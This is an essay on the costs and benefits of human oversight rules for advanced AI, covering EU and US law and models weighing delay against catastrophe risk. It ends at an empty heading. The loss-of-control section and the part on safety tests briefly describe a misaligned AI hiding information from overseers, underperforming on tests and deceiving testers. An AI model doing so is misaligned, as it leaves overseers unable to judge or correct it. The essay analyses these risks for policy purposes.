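# Human Oversight Requirements for Advanced AI: Costs and Benefits

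## What human oversight requirements are and what they trade off

A human oversight requirement is a rule that people must review, approve, monitor or be able to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its development. Legislatures have begun to enact such rules, and AI companies set others for themselves. Review can catch a system's mistakes and may help keep future systems under human direction, but it also takes time and can delay things people badly need.

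*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that checks head CT scans for brain bleeds, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the result and decides on treatment. If the tool could page the surgical team directly, requiring a clinician's approval first would delay treatment until the clinician had reviewed the scan. When the tool is right, this delay has no benefit and may harm the patient. When it is wrong, the clinician may prevent an unnecessary operation or find a bleed the tool missed. The paper lists missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary interventions among the risks of this task. Requiring a good clinician's approval makes missed findings and unnecessary operations less common, but it makes late diagnoses more common.

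The case is an illustration, with no measured delays or error rates, but it includes the quantities that matter: how often the tool is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, how long the patient waits, and how the wait affects them. Arguments over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depend on much the same quantities. But with frontier models, a wait may hold up every use of a model at once, and the worst error may be irreversible.

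### The points at which people can review

A rule can attach to almost any moment in a system's life, and the moment decides who waits.

The earliest stage for human oversight is training and internal research, when a model exists only inside the company building it. Reviewers can then stop a dangerous system before anyone outside has access to it. But they have less evidence than at any later stage, and a halt delays any benefits the finished model might have brought.

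Review before release consists largely of testing, such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. A stricter form is pre-deployment approval, which requires an outside body's permission before a model can be released. This delays access for all prospective users, but only once per model.

Once a system is in use, a rule can require a person to review each decision, as the clinician does with the scan. Each review adds only a short delay, but a system that handles a million cases needs a million reviews. Auditors can instead examine the records afterwards, which delays no decisions but doesn't undo the harm they find. Audits are useful because they help correct later decisions and because people take more care when they know somebody will check.

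Human review of a system in use can extend beyond individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues describe a real-time layer, where a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for one patient, and two layers above it. In the systemic layer, developers monitor many cases for drift (a loss of accuracy over time) and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist reading one scan could hardly notice that the tool has become slightly less accurate on scans of elderly patients, but someone with a month of aggregate data could.

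### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight versus control

With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. If the head-CT tool paged the surgeons directly and a radiologist could call them off, the radiologist would be on the loop. The patient would no longer wait for approval, but safety would depend on the radiologist spotting a false alarm before the operation began.

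Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that monitoring helps only if the person understands the system and can intervene before the damage happens. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers set its limits in advance instead of having someone monitor it. Manheim and Homewood also argue that watching a language model change code achieves little, because even the people actively developing a complex program often do not understand what a given change will affect, and that automated tests work better. Aviation combines preset limits with human monitoring by allowing automatic flight guidance only within stated ranges of altitude, speed and weather, under a crew that can take over.

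Sometimes the person in the loop is there only to approve a result the computer has already settled, which Manheim and Homewood describe as adding "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. The organisation then gets very little protection, though it still has to pay the person's salary and wait for their approval.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish "control" from "oversight", which policy documents tend to conflate. By "control" they mean operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a hard limit on what the system may do or a real-time approval step. "Oversight" either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, and it mostly concerns detection, repair and incentives. Examples include incident reports, appeals to a human reviewer and liability for harm. The distinction matters in practice because oversight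 prevents a failure only where someone also has a control to use. An alarm about strange behaviour is of little use if the supervisor cannot halt the system. Most laws use "human oversight" for both, and the wider debate has followed them.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its human oversight requirements to "high-risk" systems, which the National Law Review divides into two groups. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI inside products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it would ordinarily include a head-CT tool.

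Article 14 concerns design. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong;
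- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. A provider can therefore comply with a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, provided the oversight measures fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This duty does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national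 law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to override it, which is hard to enforce. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can observe only whether the company followed procedure by assigning someone and training them. Training records don't show whether a tired reviewer could overturn an output that is confidently stated but wrong. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument follows from the text of the Article.

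The original text of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

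Under Article 26, police need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority to use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender, but they may seek it up to 48 hours after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. This lets police act without waiting while still requiring a human check. It suits cases in which stopping and deleting the data repairs most of the harm, but not those in which the harm can't be undone, as in brain surgery.

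None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the whole Act was to apply by August 2027. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance, which together made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Manheim and Homewood had complained a year earlier that the Act assumed oversight would be effective without evidence or a clear definition, and left standards organisations to work out what it meant. The sixteen-month delay to the Annex III duties suggests that leaving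 this detail unfinished had real consequences.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots and coding agents, follow a separate, faster schedule. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials can now request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. They can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its first tool and holds these powers in reserve. It has considerable power to intervene,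 but a developer does not need its permission to release a model.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The first was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments cover risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*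 (2025) explains, so the law applies to the research stage to a limited extent. The report on a new model must mention outside evaluators only if there were any.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to write further rules. Developers and the public will be able to report incidents to that office.

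Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the first of these laws to require developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the European maximum would be a hundred times the higher Illinois figure.

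*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models nationwide. The laws require disclosure rather than approval, so a company must post its report before release, but no official has to read the report and agree with it. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe to release. Such laws therefore cause little delay, roughly the time it takes to write the documents. Their safety benefit is indirect, because it depends on what journalists, customers, courts and legislators do with the information. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a power to stop a release, which would change both the delay and the safety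 benefit.

### Loss of control, and AI that builds AI

Much of the case for reviewing frontier models rests on loss of control, a danger with no counterpart in radiology. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, which draws on the *International AI Safety Report*, describes two ways this could happen.

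In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight. An AI system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to follow, people may trust it too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human control. Someone might design it to do so, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend, for instance because developers specified a goal badly. A misaligned system could hide information from its overseers, or underperform on tests so that they underestimate its abilities.

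How likely this is remains disputed. The briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems at the time could not undermine human control but disagreed about when, if ever, they would. Newer models have since replaced the ones they were judging. The two routes also call for different remedies. An approval rule directly addresses passive loss of control by forcing an organisation to keep people involved, although control is still lost if the reviewer approves everything. When a system deceives its reviewers, the rule's protection depends on how good their tests are.

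The danger grows if AI systems take over the work in which people might otherwise notice it. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building and testing AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is automated AI research in which each system builds a more capable successor with little or no human involvement. In a human-led laboratory, people understand at least some of each new model because they made the choices that went into it. Under recursive self-improvement, they would understand less of each generation, and a flaw in one system's goals could pass to the next before anyone noticed. A rule that people must review each generation would give them a chance to find such flaws before they were passed on, but it would also limit development to the speed at which people can read and test. Whether this limit is the rule's main benefit or its main drawback depends on what one expects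 the successors to do.

A company could run several generations of research models without releasing any of them, and a rule that begins at release would never apply to those models. California's internal-use assessments and the EU's duty to notify the Commission during development are the main legal requirements so far that apply before release, and neither requires anyone outside the company to approve anything.

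### What the rules cost and what they buy

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, approaches the trade through a formula from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Reviewers miss some errors, so the benefit of a review rule is only the share of the harm that review prevents. Its costs include the time and mental effort of checking an AI system's output, which Htin counts, as well as the benefits lost when a useful application is delayed and the losses when a reviewer overrules a system that was right. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. The most demanding standard they describe is for people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone,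 so that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

Htin thinks the burden can become practically infinite. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that no clinician can see, it cannot sensibly ask the clinician to confirm them by eye. This is a persuasive argument against requiring clinicians to approve each image, but a weaker one against oversight in general, since the hospital can still compare the tool's past findings with later biopsies. The House of Lords Library describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on protocols in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people audit only what is flagged. This keeps the reviewers' workload manageable but requires trusting the monitors.

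Another drawback of oversight requirements is that they can concentrate power, though this does not show up in any single case. Whoever grants permission can also refuse it, and rules that are expensive to comply with burden the largest companies least. Over time a regulator may come to serve the firms it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Light rules also concentrate power, because they leave decisions that affect everyone to the few companies able to build frontier models.

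The most obvious benefit of human oversight is that reviewers catch errors, though how many they catch depends on how well they resist automation bias. Oversight also lowers the chance of losing control of an AI system, but this benefit is harder to measure because such a loss has not happened. A third benefit is accountability. When a named person has the authority to stop a system, an injured patient or a rejected job applicant has someone to hold responsible.

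That last benefit can turn into an injustice. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Arizona misclassified a pedestrian and killed her. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people's attention drifts when they passively watch a system that is usually reliable, and that the driver became a "liability sponge" for a fault in the design. Even if the driver was at fault, the law can make a person responsible for a machine without giving them a realistic chance of preventing what it does.

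Review during training or before release can also give researchers time for safety research, such as developing better tests for deception or better ways to read a model's internal workings. The extra time is valuable only if researchers use it well and other developers do not move ahead in the meantime, but patients who would have benefited from the model have to wait either way.

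## Models that weigh delay against the risk of catastrophe

Since 2003, philosophers and economists have built formal models of the tradeoff between delay and the risk of catastrophe. The models treat delay as a quantity someone can choose and calculate how much of it a given reduction in risk would justify. None describes a particular oversight rule. The answers range from no delay to ten million years, mainly because the modellers differ on which people to count.

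### Counting everyone who might ever live

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Our local supercluster of galaxies has around ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction still matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction loses all of it.

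The arithmetic is short. If the usable future lasts L years, a delay of d years loses about d/L of its value. Lowering the chance of extinction by an amount Δ saves about Δ of its value. The delay is worth it when

d < Δ × L

If L is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least one part in a billion.

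This calculation takes the impersonal view, which counts both people alive now and people who will exist only if things go well. It also assumes that waiting is safe. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model in which waiting is not safe, because other hazards threaten civilisation every year until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that war and pandemics together have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that superintelligence would remove that danger. A year's delay then has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. That is a million times the reduction required in the 2003 calculation, though still small. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime, and the loss from unused starlight is negligible by comparison.

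### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom remarked in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people must trade speed against safety, because those people are dying while they wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes this tradeoff. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and he adopts a strict form that covers only people alive today. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may come along, but the patient could die first.

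The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

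(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two lifespans. If life after a successful launch is worth k times what people can expect otherwise, the limit on x is 1 − 1/k. At 1,400 years, k is 35 and the limit is 97%. If superintelligence brought good medicine but left ageing alone, and people gained only 20 years, k would be 1.5 and the limit would fall to 33%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon cure ageing therefore has no reason to accept the 97% figure. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that taking a 96% risk would raise average life expectancy, which is one consideration among many in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

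### Waiting while safety improves

The choice between now and never leaves out the option most relevant to oversight, which is to launch later with a lower risk. Bostrom adds it by letting the risk shrink by a fixed percentage of itself each year as safety research advances. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀, and after a successful launch at a much lower rate m₁. Maximising expected years of life gives a simple rule: wait until the risk has fallen to

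(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then launch. Here r is the speed of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. Putting numbers into the rule gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of itself | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
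| 1% | none | 50% | none | 20% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.3 years | 1% |

In this model, the best delay is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate rate. If research barely lowers the risk, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If research lowers the risk by 5% a year, the best policy is to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still roughly one in three.

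Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. A discount rate makes distant years count for less, which lowers the value of a very long life but hardly changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. At 3% a year, the best wait in the 50% and 5% case grows from about 9 years to 15. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to under 6 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Once life after launch is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes the best wait, which then depends mainly on the chance of reaching that life.

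The acceptable risk is lower if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, which suggests that they value the 1,000th extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom models this with a standard curve from economics, using a mild curvature of 0.26 taken from research on health choices. This lowers the 97% limit only to about 93% in the choice between now and never. A steeper curve would lower it much further. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little to a life, so k is close to 1 for many people and the young have a lot to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems dispensable now because it so often comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. That may be right about old age, but it doesn't settle how much a 900th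 year is worth.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Before advanced AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can study the real system in confined conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally a long stretch in which little improves. Under these assumptions the best plan usually includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. In some scenarios it also includes hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the productive period sooner, a combination Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

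Applied to oversight, this favours pre-deployment approval over limits on training. But the fast and slow stages are assumptions without supporting data. The plan also requires the finished system to be safe to keep in the laboratory, and it may not be if the company uses it to build the next one during the pause.

Bostrom also models safety tests, the part of his analysis closest to an actual oversight rule. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and gives equal weight to seven possible risks of catastrophe, which average 50%: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single pass lowers the average risk to about 20% and a single failure raises it to about 80%, before counting any safety work. A fixed pause delays safe and dangerous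 systems equally. A rule that responds to test results can reduce both delay and danger, because it releases a system early if it keeps passing and holds it if it keeps failing.

Testing fails if a dangerous system can deceive its testers and pass as often as a safe one. A pass then carries no information, so the average risk stays at 50%. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

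### What a year's delay has to achieve

Most oversight rules would add months, or at most a year or two, so the useful calculation is the marginal one. Let p be the risk if launch happens now, p′ the risk if it happens a year later, and m the share of people who die in between. Someone alive today reaches the long life with probability 1 − p if the launch is now, and (1 − m)(1 − p′) if it is in a year. Waiting is better when

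p − p′ > m × (1 − p′)

To be worthwhile, a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success after the delay. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the chance of success is 80%, the delay must cut the risk by more than about 0.61 percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point saves 82 million lives on average, while a year's delay loses up to 62 million.

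The larger the initial risk, the smaller the share of it a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that level, removing less than one hundredth of the risk is enough. If the risk is 1%, the year has to remove about three quarters of it. Two people who agree on the ethics and on how good safety research is could still disagree about whether a year of review is worthwhile, because one thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 1%.

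Bostrom's models use an annual death rate of 2.5% rather than 0.76%. A constant death rate has to be 2.5% to give people 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low in youth and climb with age. His models therefore overstate the harm of a short delay by more than three times. With 0.76% in the waiting rule and safety progress of 5% a year, the risk at which launching becomes better than waiting falls from 32% to about 12%. The 0.76% rate doesn't hold for decades, since today's population will grow old and die faster. But it is more accurate for delays of a year or two, and it suggests that delays for oversight are considerably less harmful than Bostrom's tables show.

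The choice of what to count moves the bar much further than that. For an 80% chance of success, the options compare as follows:

| What a year of waiting costs | Smallest cut in catastrophe risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Deaths at the 2.5% rate in Bostrom's models | about 2 percentage points |
| Deaths at today's actual rate | about 0.6 points |
| A 0.1% chance that something else ends civilisation (impersonal view) | about 0.08 points |
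| Only the lost use of the stars (impersonal view) | less than a ten-millionth of a point |

The marginal sum counts every death during the year as one that an earlier launch would have prevented. It leaves out the year of ordinary life that survivors live while they wait, so it slightly overstates the bar for justifying a delay. It also allows only two outcomes, a very long life for everyone or death for everyone. This excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, or live under whoever controls the machines. Some of those futures could be worse than death, which would make caution more valuable.

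The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same chance, m, of dying during a year's delay. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, while a patient with a 30% chance of dying in that year should want the delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by roughly 20 or 30 percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many welfare economists do, therefore favours an earlier launch. The benefit of a delay also depends on how much safer it makes the launch, which may be not at all. If a rule holds up a launch for a year only so that the developer can write documents, as many people die waiting as in any other year's delay, but the risk of catastrophe doesn't fall.

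### What economists add

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 2024 in which the benefit of AI is higher income. A society can run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. It can stop at any time and keep its gains. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. Jones puts today's value at about 6. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from each extra dollar.

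How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the society should run the AI for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, which many economists find just as plausible, it should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. In that second case, wellbeing can never rise more than a sixth above its present level, so even limitless wealth wouldn't justify a one-off gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction. No survey or experiment has measured how quickly the benefit shrinks precisely enough to choose between these answers.

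The tolerable risk is much higher when Jones assumes that AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption within a year, which is why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. The policy case for taking large risks therefore depends on medical advances, particularly those that extend life, since faster economic growth alone justifies only much smaller risks.

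In 2025, Jones asked how much money to spend on reducing the risk. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that a typical person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States. In most of Jones's simulations, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of national income each year on making AI safer, even when future generations are given no weight. Money can partly substitute for delay. A government that paid for more testing staff could finish the same review sooner, so patients would wait less with no loss of safety.

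Other economists disagree about how people learn whether a technology is dangerous. In a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, industries adopt a productive new technology one after another, and society gradually learns whether the technology can cause a disaster. If it can, some industries that depend on it will be unable to switch back. In the model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as trouble-free years build confidence. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can even warrant slower adoption.

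Joshua Gans objected in 2024 that much of this learning comes from use. Hospitals, for example, have to use a tool to discover how it fails there. When knowledge comes from use, earlier adoption reveals harms sooner, and the case for adopting early is stronger if people can withdraw the technology afterwards. Gans seems to be right about tools like the head-CT tool, whose mistakes come to light and which a hospital can switch off. Acemoglu and Lensman have the stronger argument where the first serious failure could be irreversible. A rule could reflect both arguments by allowing reversible uses under monitoring and requiring prior approval for systems that nobody could recall.

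Faster growth might also reduce the total risk, an argument Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020 and later developed with Philip Trammell. Humanity may be in a dangerous period, able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the total is about 18% if this period lasts 200 years, but under 10% if growth shortens it to 100 years. Richer societies also spend a larger share of their income on safety, as they already do on health.

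This argument works for dangers that accumulate over time. But much of the worry about superintelligence is about the danger of building it, however long that takes. Hurrying doesn't reduce that danger, and increases it if each new system gets less safety research. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid stagnation, but a weaker reason to skip a review before a particularly dangerous step.

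### Objections to counting this way

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, attacks Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today. He credits Bostrom with shaping his views but finds the argument for speed abhorrent. He accuses Bostrom of presenting a case for rushing while being able to answer objections by saying it is only a calculation from one moral viewpoint. Bostrom does state that he counts only people alive today, leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and disclaims policy prescriptions. But the paper closes with a practical slogan, which policymakers are more likely to remember than that restriction.

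Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer delay than counting only existing people would. If the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best launch for existing people comes after about 9 years, with a 32% risk of extinction and a life expectancy of 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait almost 22 years, which would halve the risk to about 16%. They can wait this long because, close to the best date, further delay changes life expectancy little while the risk keeps falling.

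Häggström also objects that people want things other than years of good life. He expects that most people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. In the earlier formula, refusing a 1% risk means that k is below about 1.01, as though 1,400 years were worth barely more than 40. Hardly anyone would say that about their own lifespan, so the more natural reading is that they care about their children and about humanity continuing, which a sum of individual lifespans leaves out. Bostrom replies that concern for family roughly cancels out, since grandparents want more time for their grandchildren and the grandchildren want their grandparents cured. That reply addresses the wish for relatives to live long, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

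Häggström's third complaint is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom does not discuss this in his paper. One could reply that a delay also kills people who never agreed to it, an objection with some force, especially for patients who are already ill. But most moral traditions distinguish between letting a disease run its course and exposing everyone to a new danger, and a company that launches chooses that danger for everyone else.

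The benefits of launching also depend on who gets the long lives. If only a tenth of people receive them and the rest live out their 40 years, the average is 176 years, and launching still raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 77%. But for the nine tenths left out, k is 1, so any risk only lowers their life expectancy. The claim that the poor should want an early launch likewise holds only if the treatments reach them. Bostrom himself notes that medical innovations need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Cheap mass production might solve this, as it did for vaccines, but the model is built on the assumption that the problem is solved.

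The 97% figure also looks odd when people's chances of dying are uneven. Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people killed, so a plan that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years of life scores the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would call the first plan mass murder, yet the second is arguably worse because the first leaves some survivors to carry on. Bostrom's more elaborate models lower the 97% figure, but the two kinds of plan still score the same.

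The waiting rule in Bostrom's model eventually allows a launch, despite another objection that anyone who repeats the calculation a year later, for the people alive then, will find the same delay again. The rule is to launch when the risk reaches a certain level, and that level doesn't depend on the date. If the best delay is three years today, then after a year of progress the risk is nearer to that level and the remaining wait is two years.

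Delay can become endless when something outside the model keeps renewing the reason to wait. New systems might grow more dangerous as fast as research makes the old ones safer. Or people might discount the near future so steeply that they always choose to postpone. Bostrom adds that if young, healthy people always make the decision, each new group may have its own reasons to wait for decades. A review rule with a written standard for release guards against endless delay better than a pause with no stated end.

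Delay also does less harm if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then do people about as much harm as a delay of less than 10 years does now. He treats this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is, although a good chance of it would change the main result. If narrow medical AI can deliver many of the treatments without more general systems, a government could make delay less harmful by allowing medical AI while holding back the general systems that might escape control, so that m falls during the wait.

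### Would a pause ever end?

These models assume that the decision-maker controls exactly how long a delay lasts, but in politics that control is weaker. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. Work could move to secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Rules could slow useful applications without reducing the main danger. The most important risk in his framework is that a short moratorium becomes a permanent ban.

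Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but has a chance q of never ending. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, existing people gain from it only if q is below about 11%. The impersonal view gives nearly the same limit if a world that never builds superintelligence has lost almost all of its potential. If such a world could still flourish, the limit is higher. The two moral views are therefore much closer here than on a year's delay, and the dispute is largely about history and politics.

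Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, thinks q is low (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares the worry about permanent delay to that of someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that for ever is a long time, and that people won't forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

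*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the same forum, takes the other side. It argues that AI progress depends on the slow improvement of chips and a huge flow of investment, and that investment depends on momentum and mood. If a pause scared investors off, they would be hard to win back, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little money and little progress. Because investors would cause the slowdown, the argument doesn't require any government to keep the ban in place.

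Both could be right, because an AI winter isn't permanent. Chips would keep improving, and somebody would try again after 30 or 50 years. On an impersonal view that delay is a small loss, provided civilisation survives it, but on a person-affecting view it is close to a permanent ban, since many people alive today would die before the work resumed. Grace's reassurance that humanity would restart eventually therefore doesn't help a 60-year-old who wants a cure, and wolajacy's warning about investors matters little to anyone whose main concern is the next million years. The warning is also weaker for smaller interruptions. An open-ended halt across the whole industry might end a boom, but a three-month review that investors can predict is unlikely to.

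Some pause designs limit the danger in advance. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a single company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. Bostrom likes a similar arrangement, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Neither pause needs a new enforcement body, and both end automatically. They are also short, since Bostrom estimates the current lead at a few months. At today's death rate, a three-month pause has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about a fifth of a percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive now.

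## Models of what human review costs and what it catches

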